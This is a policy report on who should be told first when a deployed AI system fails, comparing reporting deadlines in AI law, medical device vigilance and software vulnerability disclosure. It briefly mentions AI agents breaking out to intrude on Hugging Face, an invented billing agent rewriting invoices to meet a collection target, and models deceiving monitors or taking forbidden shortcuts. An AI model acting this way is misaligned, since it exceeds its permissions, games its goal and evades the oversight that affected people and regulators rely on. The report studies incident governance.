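# Who should hear first when a deployed AI system fails

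## Who can be told, and when the clock starts

When an AI system fails after its release, the company behind it has to decide on a notification order, meaning whom to tell, in what sequence, and how long each recipient may have to wait. Older industries settled on different orders long ago. Makers of medical devices investigate and then report to a regulator by a deadline, people who find software flaws usually write to the vendor in private, and airlines call accident investigators at once. AI companies are still working out their notification orders under new laws in California, New York and the European Union.

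Different people can use news of a failure in different ways, and they sometimes hear it in an order nobody chose. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents may have been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

A failure often involves two companies. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the AI model. The deployer uses someone else's AI system in its own work, as a hospital does when it buys a triage assistant. An affected party is any person or organisation that the failure harms or exposes, whether or not they are a customer of either company.

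### The possible recipients

The developer's own safety staff can stop the model for every customer at once, read its logs and run it again under test, which nobody outside the developer can do. But if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download, only the people running the copies can stop them. Safety staff also work for managers who have a product to ship and can overrule them.

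A deployer can switch the system off in its own business and go back to doing the work by hand, often within the hour and before anyone finds the cause. It usually also knows which patients, applicants or account holders the system dealt with, which the developer often does not. Affected parties can protect themselves. For example, a patient can ask for a second reading of a scan, and a firm can change leaked passwords. These steps don't repair the model, but only the affected parties can take them, and they become less useful with each day of delay.

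Other developers can check whether their own models share the weakness. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer that revises its safety levels after hearing of a new capability or risk elsewhere. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the pilot. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so information shared under the agreement does not reach a regulator that way.

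A regulator can order a correction and compare reports from many companies. An authority with twenty similar reports may recognize a defect where each deployer saw only one odd result. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says the purpose of the EU duty is that authorities should spot harmful patterns early and take corrective measures in time. Public authorities can also compel evidence. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In many countries, though, no law requires a developer to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) collected 105 records on serious-incident reporting, and 78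 of them state that there is no rule.

An independent investigator neither built the system nor polices it, so the developer and its critics might both believe the investigator's published findings about what caused the failure. Some investigators have legal power to demand evidence. Others see only what the developer lets them see, so telling them early is less useful.

A public announcement reaches people the sender cannot identify, including users of copies the developer does not control. It also reaches attackers, and nobody can take it back. A company can tell a regulator today and the public next month, but if it tells the public first, the regulator finds out at the same time.

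### Awareness date, initial notice and full report

Reporting deadlines run from the awareness date, the moment at which an organisation counts as knowing of a failure. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a US maker of medical devices 30 calendar days to report after the day it becomes aware of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?* (the FDA is the US regulator for drugs and devices) treats the company as aware as soon as any of its employees is. If a support clerk reads a complaint on 1 March and mentions it to nobody until 20 March, the report is still due on 31 March, which leaves the engineers eleven days.

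Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024), which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, has a different trigger. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If engineers find on 9 March that the system is likely linked to the clerk's complaint, the report is due that day. If they find nothing, it is due on 16 March, assuming the clerk's knowledge counts as the company's. Without the 15-day limit, a provider could delay its report by investigating slowly.

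A company that must report within days will often not know the cause, so some regimes require a short initial notice that something has happened, followed by a full report on causes, effects and corrections. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of what AI agents do, summarises two EU examples. Under the NIS2 directive, essential and important entities owe an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. The Cyber Resilience Act gives makers of digital products 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a notification, both counted from when they become aware of an event such as an attack.

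The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume someone has already analysed the cause, because they produce premature and unreliable reports. Reporting in stages meets most of that objection, provided the recipient accepts "cause unknown" as an answer. The European Commission's draft template for AI incidents partly allows for this. The initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive cause goes in the final report (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The same review found that other proposed templates, including one from the OECD, include detailed causal categories from the outset.

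Telling someone "first" can mean telling them before anyone else or telling several recipients in the same hour. For instance, a US importer of medical devices must send its report of a death or serious injury to the FDA and a copy to the manufacturer, under the eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Messages sent at the same time can differ. At 14:00 a developer could tell its deployers to disable one feature, send the regulator a description of what it found in the logs, and tell another developer which test reproduces the behaviour. Many disagreements about who should hear first become smaller when each recipient gets only what it needs to act.

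### Where the time goes

The delay before anyone outside the organisation acts has four parts. A person or monitor has to detect a sign of the failure, a person has to recognise what the sign means, the organisation has to tell someone, and the recipient has to act. A company can detect a sign without recognising what it means. Sabin reported, for example, that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

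An invented case shows how a reporting deadline can affect when a regulator acts. A firm supplies dental clinics with a billing agent, a program in which an AI model takes actions through other software. On day 0 the agent starts altering invoices. A monitor flags the changes on day 6, and an engineer files them as a formatting bug. On day 15 a colleague realises that the agent is rewriting the invoices to meet a collection target. The law gives the firm 15 days from that point to report, and it reports on day 30. The regulator orders the agent switched off three days later.

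| Part of the delay | Days, with a 15-day deadline | Days, with a 1-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 6 | 6 |
| Recognising | 9 | 9 |
| Telling | 15 | 1 |
| Acting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 19 |

The shorter deadline saves 14 days, all from the time taken to report the failure. Even an instant report would leave a delay of 18 days. Who is told affects how quickly someone can act. If the firm tells the clinics as well as the regulator on day 16, the clinics can switch the agent off that afternoon.

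Lawmakers could also start the clock at the alert on day 6. A 15-day deadline would then fall on day 21, but the firm would miss a 1-day deadline before anyone there had understood the alert. Such a rule may push firms to look at alerts sooner, but it would not give their staff the skill to interpret them.

Public health officials have measured a similar split in real events. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, timed 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were 6 days to detect the event, 0 days to notify and 8 days to complete the early response. The most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of the 41 obstacles that officials named, was that health workers did not suspect the disease, which this report calls a failure to recognise.

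The countries chose which events to include, so the medians may not be typical. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers a larger set of 1,435 events from Thailand in 2024 and 2025. For the most dangerous diseases, notification was on time in 95% of cases and detection in only 71%. Across all events, however, notification was the weakest step, on time in 73% of cases compared with 85% for detection. Reporting deadlines are therefore worth having even where detection is the bigger problem for the worst cases. They may matter more for AI than for outbreaks, because a developer that reports a failure is often admitting its own fault, while a clinic that reports measles is not.

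Outsiders detect many AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that warning signs are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so no single organisation sees them all. A plan therefore has to cover incoming reports as well as outgoing messages. Deployers and affected parties need an address to write to, and somebody at the developer has to read what arrives.

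### Four kinds of failure

Who should be told first depends partly on what has gone wrong. An ordinary fault is an unintended malfunction, such as a triage tool misreading dates after an update. Deployers need to know about it quickly, and keeping it secret helps nobody. A security flaw is a weakness that an attacker could use, so publicizing it early can cause the harm that the warning was meant to prevent. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by having a chatbot write fraudulent letters. The developer can close the account, and the police may want to be told before the culprit learns that the misuse has been discovered.

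Model misbehaviour is a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user. OpenAI now treats it as a separate category. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company published in September 2026 together with six reports, covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. One reason for the separate category, according to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and recognising it can take several specialist teams.

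The first hours are harder here, partly because the cause is unknown. Suppose a log shows an agent copying files that it had no reason to touch. The cause could be a mistake in the permissions, an intruder who hijacked the agent, a user who asked for the files, or a model that found a forbidden shortcut to finishing its task. Whom to call first depends on the cause, which can take days to establish. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes the same difficulty in catastrophic cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. He lists verification as a separate step after detection and calls it very challenging. The cause also affects containment. He would use automatic circuit-breakers for an accident, and planned, escalating measures against a system that adapts to resist them.

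A failure may also cause no visible harm. If a model deceives its monitors but is caught before anyone is injured, the event is a near miss, and laws differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. When there is no injured party to complain, the developer's own staff and monitors may be the only source of information, so a developer that keeps quiet is unlikely to be contradicted.

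Meanwhile, the same model may be running elsewhere, since one trained model can serve thousands of deployers. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint of the suspect model family, six days after its staff had reported the family shut down. A deployer that has seen nothing wrong may still be exposed, and it cannot know that until someone tells it.

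### How to judge an order

This report compares notification orders on three outcomes. Concealment means withholding a known failure, delaying the news of it or leaving out details. It is the hardest outcome to measure because successful cover-ups go uncounted, and the evidence comes from cases that surfaced some other way. Speed of repair is the time from the awareness date until every running copy has a fix. Switching a system off stops the harm but does not count as repair, because the fault returns when the system is switched back on.

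Regulator knowledge is what the authority understands about failures across the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reports from developers and users narrow the gap between what companies know and what government knows. The number of reports is a poor measure of regulator knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can hide serious cases among trivial ones, and that a body able to receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them.

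A notification order can do well on one outcome and badly on another. If only the developer's engineers hear of a flaw for 90 days, they may repair it quickly while the regulator learns nothing. The regulator would learn more if companies had to report every anomaly within 24 hours, but staff would then have a reason not to write anomalies down. The Forum similarly argues that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is plausible, but the Forum's members are among the companies such duties would bind, and the claim needs evidence from industries that have tried both.

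## Medical devices: the manufacturer investigates and reports on a deadline

Since December 1984, US law has required medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Their record is a long test of one notification order, in which the manufacturer investigates a failure and must tell the regulator by a fixed date. Such systems, usually called vigilance systems, also take reports from hospitals.

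### The US procedure

Part 803 of the federal device regulations covers reports of harm and malfunctions, and Part 806 covers repairs and recalls.

1. Someone on a hospital's medical staff learns of facts which reasonably suggest that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), an injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The hospital counts as aware from that moment, even if its risk manager hears a week later. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* describes confusion among health facilities on exactly this point.

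2. The hospital reports within 10 work days, meaning Monday to Friday without federal holidays. It reports a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, unless it does not know who made the device, in which case it writes to the FDA. The FDA otherwise gets the hospital's injuries in an annual summary, due on 1 January. Hospitals need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* says they may do so voluntarily.

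3. The manufacturer decides whether it has a reportable event. It has to investigate each event and evaluate the cause, and the eCFR text treats anything it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device as information it already has. It can drop the matter if a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the harm. It must then keep the information behind that decision where FDA inspectors can read it.

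4. If the event is reportable, the manufacturer tells the FDA within 30 calendar days. Its duty is wider than the hospital's, because it includes near misses: malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A manufacturer that lacks some of the facts files anyway and explains what is missing. Under the eCFR's section on supplemental reports, it has 30 calendar days to pass on each new piece of required information.

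5. Some events need a faster report, within 5 work days. The eCFR's section on 5-day reports gives two triggers. One is that the manufacturer realises it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The other is a written request from the FDA, which then applies to later events of the same kind.

6. A manufacturer that repairs or withdraws devices already in use to reduce a health risk reports this within 10 working days of starting, under the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. The report lists everyone who received the device and attaches every message sent to them. The manufacturer can skip it if a Part 803 report has already covered the action. If it thinks no report is due, it has to write down why, and a designated person has to review the reasons.

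The 30-day clock starts when any employee learns of the event. But when the manufacturer itself identifies the need for urgent action, the 5-day clock starts only once that need is known to a manager or supervisor of technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or to an employee whose job includes handling adverse event reports. A junior engineer can therefore know about the danger for two weeks without starting the 5-day clock.

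Several rules are meant to reduce the risks of reporting. A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and the manufacturer may deny that it did. The FDA removes trade secrets before it publishes a report, and it can identify the hospital that filed one only in limited circumstances. But neither part sets a deadline for manufacturers to warn other hospitals that use the same device.

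### The EU procedure

Articles 87 to 89 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, set the manufacturer's reporting deadline by the severity of the event. The manufacturer has at most 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Within those limits, it must report an ordinary serious incident immediately once a causal link is reasonably possible, and a death as soon as it suspects a link. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it, and it can send an incomplete first report if necessary.

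Under the Regulation, member states are to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report incidents, while national law determines whether hospitals must do so. These reports go to the national authority, which passes them to the manufacturer without delay. The authority can therefore hear first, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to withhold a complaint. If the manufacturer thinks the event was not serious, it must explain why, and the authority can overrule it.

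The manufacturer still leads the investigation. It must tell the authority before altering the device or a sample in a way that could spoil later tests. The authority monitors the investigation and can intervene or open its own. The manufacturer then files a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action.

The manufacturer tells users about the problem in a field safety notice. Except in an emergency, it reports the planned repair or recall to the authority before starting, and sends the draft notice for comment. The notice must identify the device, explain the malfunction and its risks "without understating the level of risk", and tell users what to do. The manufacturer then sends it to users without delay and enters it in a public EU database. A duty to tell users, with rules on what the message contains, is the main thing the EU procedure adds to the American one.

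China, Canada and Japan set shorter deadlines than the United States for reporting device-related deaths. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists the limits as 24 hours in China, 10 days in Canada and generally 15 days in Japan, compared with 30 days for a US manufacturer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) would extend the EU's 15-day limit to 30 days, except for public health threats, deaths and serious deterioration in health, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, traces the wider proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices.

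### One pump failure under both sets of rules

In an invented case, an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, delivers a sedative ten times too fast after a software update. The patient stops breathing, and intensive care staff save her. To keep the comparison simple, we assume the hospital tells the manufacturer on the same day in both jurisdictions.

| What happens in 2026 | Next step in the US | Next step in the EU |
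|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March: the overdose, which staff link to the pump | Hospital tells the manufacturer by 16 March | No EU-wide deadline for the hospital |
| Mon 16 March: the manufacturer hears | Report to the FDA by 15 April | Report to the authority by 26 March, or sooner if it suspects the pump |
| Wed 25 March: a manager sees the same fault at three hospitals and concludes that the pumps need urgent action | Urgent report by 1 April | Report by 27 March, if this is a serious public health threat |
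| Fri 27 March: the manufacturer starts to replace the software | Correction report by 10 April, unless an earlier report covers it | Report to the authority before work starts, unless urgent; safety notice to users without delay |
| Mon 20 April: engineers find the faulty line of code | Supplement by 20 May | Final report, with no fixed date |

If the manager never makes the connection, everyone involved in the United States can meet every deadline without the FDA hearing of the near-fatal overdose until 15 April, 44 days after it happened. If the patient had died, the hospital would have reported the death to the FDA itself by 16 March. The FDA can therefore learn of the same pump failure a month later if the patient survives.

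The EU authority hears by 26 March only because this hospital wrote to the manufacturer within two weeks. Under either procedure, a fourth hospital with the same update could keep using its pumps until 27 March unless somebody warned it informally.

### How late the reports arrive

That example assumes people report, and many do not. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey on materiovigilance among healthcare professionals* pooled surveys of health workers. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different groups of surveys, and results varied widely from survey to survey, so the gap is a rough guide. It still suggests that information about many adverse events is lost before any manufacturer's deadline starts to run.

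The evidence on the manufacturer's step is much better. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Dhruva, Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined every initial manufacturer report that reached MAUDE, the FDA's public database, between September 2019 and December 2022, a total of 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. For each report, it counted the days between when the manufacturer said it was notified and when the FDA received the report.

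| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the 600,497 reports shown to be late, two thirds reached the FDA more than six months after the manufacturer was notified. A few extra days of testing are unlikely to explain delays that long. The BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a total of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that total includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time.

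According to the BMJ Group's figures, about 7% of death reports (1,004) were late, compared with about 14% of malfunction reports. But late reports were more common for the highest-risk class of devices, which includes many implants, than for the lowest-risk class (22.4% versus 6.9% of reports with usable dates).

Three companies filed most of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) accounted for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Other manufacturers still filed around 271,000 late reports, but the concentration suggests that most manufacturers can meet a 30-day deadline most of the time.

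Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them. Its on-time reports came in steadily, but its late ones all arrived in the month the company announced a recall. A regulator watching the monthly count for that monitor would have seen nothing unusual until the company was already acting.

None of this shows that the companies meant to hide anything. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, its technicians had recorded faults that nobody had recognized as reportable. The pandemic may explain some of the other late reports. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* describes 2,080 dental implant reports, apparently submitted in bulk by one manufacturer, with stock wording that cited FDA guidance on reporting in a pandemic.

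The data have other limits, several of which probably make the record look better than it was. Manufacturers supply the notification dates themselves, so a firm that enters a later date appears punctual. The database does not mark which reports fell under the 5-day rule, so a report that was due in five days but took 20 counts as on time. Events that a manufacturer never reported are missing. The study also could not measure how many patients the delays harmed.

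Dhruva and colleagues recommend warning letters and penalties under existing law, and a published list of firms with many late reports. They also recommend that the FDA use insurance claims and health records, so that it could detect a failing device without waiting for the manufacturer's report. This last proposal matters most for the question of who should hear first, because it gives the regulator information that the manufacturer does not control.

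### Four failures, by who knew

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer whether the machine could have malfunctioned in the way he suspected, and its engineers said no. In July 1985, the machine injured a second patient, in Ontario. When a hospital in Washington State wrote to the manufacturer about a third injury, the manufacturer replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

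A hospital in Texas had its first accident the next month. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, the hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could trigger the error at will by editing the treatment settings quickly. Both Texas patients died of their injuries.

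Each hospital had one strange event, and only the manufacturer was in a position to connect them. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, and the FDA learned of the Georgia accident only after those in Texas. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but hospitals still report patient injuries only to the manufacturer, so the FDA depends on the manufacturer to pass on most injury reports promptly.

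In 2002 Guidant found that one of its implanted defibrillators, the Ventak Prizm 2, could short-circuit when it tried to deliver a shock. The company changed the design of new units that year, but it kept selling older stock and did not tell doctors whose patients already had the older version. In March 2005 a 21-year-old man with one of these devices died. His doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, learned from Guidant that it knew of other failures, and urged it to warn physicians. Guidant declined, so they went to the *New York Times*. Guidant wrote to doctors in May 2005, as the newspaper prepared to publish.

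Guidant later pleaded guilty to federal charges, which included giving the FDA a misleading report about the change to the Prizm, and agreed to pay more than $296 million. The case also points to a gap in the steps above. Part 806 applies when a manufacturer corrects or removes devices that have left its control. A company that improves only the units still on the production line has arguably done neither, even though it evidently knows the older ones are worse.

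The Philips case concerns how a manufacturer decides which complaints to report to the regulator. In 2021 the company recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them could break down into particles that patients might inhale. Reporters at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports, dating back to 2010, before it told the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. By the FDA's count, Philips filed only 30 reports that it linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021. More than 100,000 came in over the next three years, although publicity about the recall must have prompted many of them. Philips replied that it had assessed the complaints case by case and understood their significance only in early 2021.

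Even if that account is true, it would be a bad way to filter, since a fault that spreads slowly across millions of machines may look minor in every complaint. Under step 3 of the US procedure, a qualified person judges each event, and someone who judges events separately can be reasonable every time and still miss the pattern. EU law partly covers this by requiring manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in incidents that are not serious in themselves.

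In the fourth case, manufacturers told the regulator, but the regulator did not tell the public. The FDA can let a manufacturer replace individual reports with periodic summaries, and from the late 1990s it did so under a program it called alternative summary reporting. Companies sent in lists of events that the agency considered well understood, and the FDA kept these lists out of its public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the practice in March 2019. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the unpublished lists held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the database before choosing a stapler would have missed most of the reported malfunctions.

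The FDA closed the programme that year and released records of more than 5 million events. It still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions from some manufacturers, under a voluntary programme that began in August 2018. Summaries are a sensible way to handle a large volume of reports, and the EU also allows them for incidents that are common and well documented or whose cause the manufacturer has found. The closed programme caused harm because its summaries were left out of the place where doctors looked.

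### The case for letting the manufacturer hear first

The strongest reason for this order is that the manufacturer knows the most. It has the design files, can take apart the failed unit, and receives complaints from every hospital that uses the product. A hospital that reports a "pump error" often cannot tell whether the cause was the software, a worn part or a nurse's mistake. AI developers can make the same argument.

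The volume of reports is another reason. Even after removing complaints they thought irrelevant, manufacturers sent the FDA about 1.3 million reports a year in the period the BMJ study covers, and about 65% of these were about malfunctions. More than 95% of reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, as Schneider notes, so a regulator that relied on hospitals alone would know far less.

The four cases support the first argument only in part. Guidant was quick to find its fault and fixed new units within the year. The Therac-25 engineers knew their product best but were poor judges of whether it had failed. They were so sure of their design that they dismissed correct reports, and a hospital physicist found what they could not.

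The record on filtering is worse. A manufacturer may be right to remove a report as noise, but nobody outside the company can tell unless an inspector later reads the file. The 71% on-time share covers only the reports that manufacturers chose to send, so it does not measure filtering. The record therefore gives little reason to trust a system to prevent concealment when the manufacturer is the only route to the regulator. It better supports keeping the manufacturer as the investigator and telling other people about failures at the same time.

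US hospitals could easily copy serious-injury reports to the FDA, as they already do with deaths, because they use the same form for both. In the pump example, the agency would hear on 16 March instead of 15 April, and the manufacturer would still have its 30 days to investigate. The FDA would receive more raw and duplicate reports, and would need staff or software to match each one with the manufacturer's later account. This would add to the workload of an agency that already accepts summaries to reduce it. But if the manufacturer's report never came, the FDA would have the hospital's copy and could ask why.

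For the surgeons who used the staplers and for Guidant's patients, the useful part of the EU procedure is the field safety notice, which goes to the people who can act on it. Copying the regulator on reports would not have helped the surgeons, because their regulator already knew about the problem, and it would not have told the patients that a newer version of their device was safer. But the notice depends on the manufacturer deciding to correct devices already in use, or on an authority that knows enough to require it.

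## Software flaws: the vendor hears first and the public hears later

Makers of medical devices usually control what anyone else learns about a failure. Software vendors have less control, because outsiders find many of the flaws in their products and can publish them at any time. Researchers and vendors have settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an agreed embargo. Device makers have less reason for such secrecy, because a warning about a faulty pump rarely gives anyone a new way to hurt patients.

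### From discovery to publication

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes a report, which names the affected versions, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes what an attacker could do. Careless reports waste the vendor's time. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, a security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, including those that start with an AI system. OpenAI reported flaws to the software company JFrog in July 2026, for example.

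2. The finder sends the report to the vendor's security address, and the publication deadline usually starts running. The vendor may not answer, or may say that the flaw is harmless. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, long dealt with refusals by publishing the details, on the reasoning that a bug not worth fixing needs no secrecy.

3. If the vendor stays silent, or several vendors share the flaw, the finder can bring in a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to reach the vendor. A coordinator helps most when the finder cannot know which products contain the faulty code.

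4. During the embargo, the participants decide whom else to tell. Companies that repackage the software need time to adapt the fix, and hosting companies may be able to block attacks before it is ready. But each new recipient could leak the secret. Project Zero has declined most requests to share its reports, because it saw embargo lists cause leaks, slow down patches and admit some companies but not others without a consistent rule.

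5. The vendor writes, tests and releases a fix. The release gives away much of the secret, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. If one vendor releases early, it exposes the customers of all the others.

6. The finder and vendor publish a description, usually with a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of flaws. Users still have to install the fix. The policy under which OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks and other faults in how its models behave, although some researchers want developers to handle those in a similar way.

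### How long vendors get

If the vendor does nothing, the flaw becomes public when the deadline passes. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero allowed 90 days from its early years until 2026, and from 2021 it added 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. Both shorten the wait when attackers are already using a flaw.

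Two organisations announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, with no extra time for installing the fix. The wait is 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

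Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw on 1 March 2027 and the vendor never fixes it. The policies lead to these dates:

| Policy | Publication date | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31 March | Flaws that vendors cannot fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure |
| CERT/CC | 15 April | Very serious or trivial threats, or changes to a technical standard |
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero | 30 April | Details already public, a vendor's request to publish, rare hardware cases |
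| Project Zero, under its old rule | 30 May | Up to 14 more days if a fix was about to arrive |
| OpenAI | None set | OpenAI decides case by case |

OpenAI normally waits for the vendor's consent before publishing a flaw. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect people. It may also report the flaw to bodies like CERT/CC or to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argues that AI will find more bugs, and increasingly complex ones, which vendors may need longer to fix properly.

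That may be true of some bugs, but the policy gives a vendor with a slow repair team no deadline. OpenAI would have to judge that the vendor has been careless and then decide to confront it. With a fixed deadline, the finder doesn't have to make that decision, and every vendor is treated alike.

Project Zero also now announces that a flaw exists before it publishes the details. Willis (2025) announced in July that the team would publish four facts within about a week of each report: the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. He wanted to help companies that build on other companies' components. A phone maker, for instance, may not know that its chip supplier has a fix waiting, and the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone maker ships it. After seeing the early notice, the phone maker can at least ask the supplier whether there is a fix.

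In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked that the change puts more pressure on vendors, but he thought a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Willis accepted that some vendors would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix, and argued that the notices contain nothing that would help an attacker.

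Willis's second point is weaker now than it was in 2025, because an attacker with a capable AI model can use it to search the named product for the flaw mentioned in the notice. Even so, the policy shows that a finder can warn the public early without explaining how to exploit the flaw. A developer that discovers a weakness in its model could do the same.

### Does the threat of publication speed up repairs?

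The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website where people posted flaws, to compare how vendors behaved before and after a flaw became public. It estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day.

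If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the patch will take 100 days on average. If publication raises that chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days, counted from publication. Real vendors do not work at such a constant rate, but the example shows the rough size of the effect.

The software flaws in the study date from the early 2000s, and finders chose which ones to publish. If they tended to publish when a patch was nearly ready, the model's estimate of publication's effect would include repairs that were coming anyway. The study also measures what happens after publication, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of the threat of publication.

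The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) reanalyses data that the researchers had released and finds a more mixed result. Vendors fixed privately reported flaws sooner than public ones, possibly because finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors repair those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, however, the blogger concluded that private reporting lengthened the wait for a patch by 35%, or by 63% in a later version.

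The 35% figure looks like a misreading. The model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so its positive result for private reporting means faster patches. At average severity, the printed figures link private reporting with slower patches only in 2003, the last of the three years. The model explains little of the variation in the data and is too weak to overturn the published study, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the analysis handles differences between public and private flaws.

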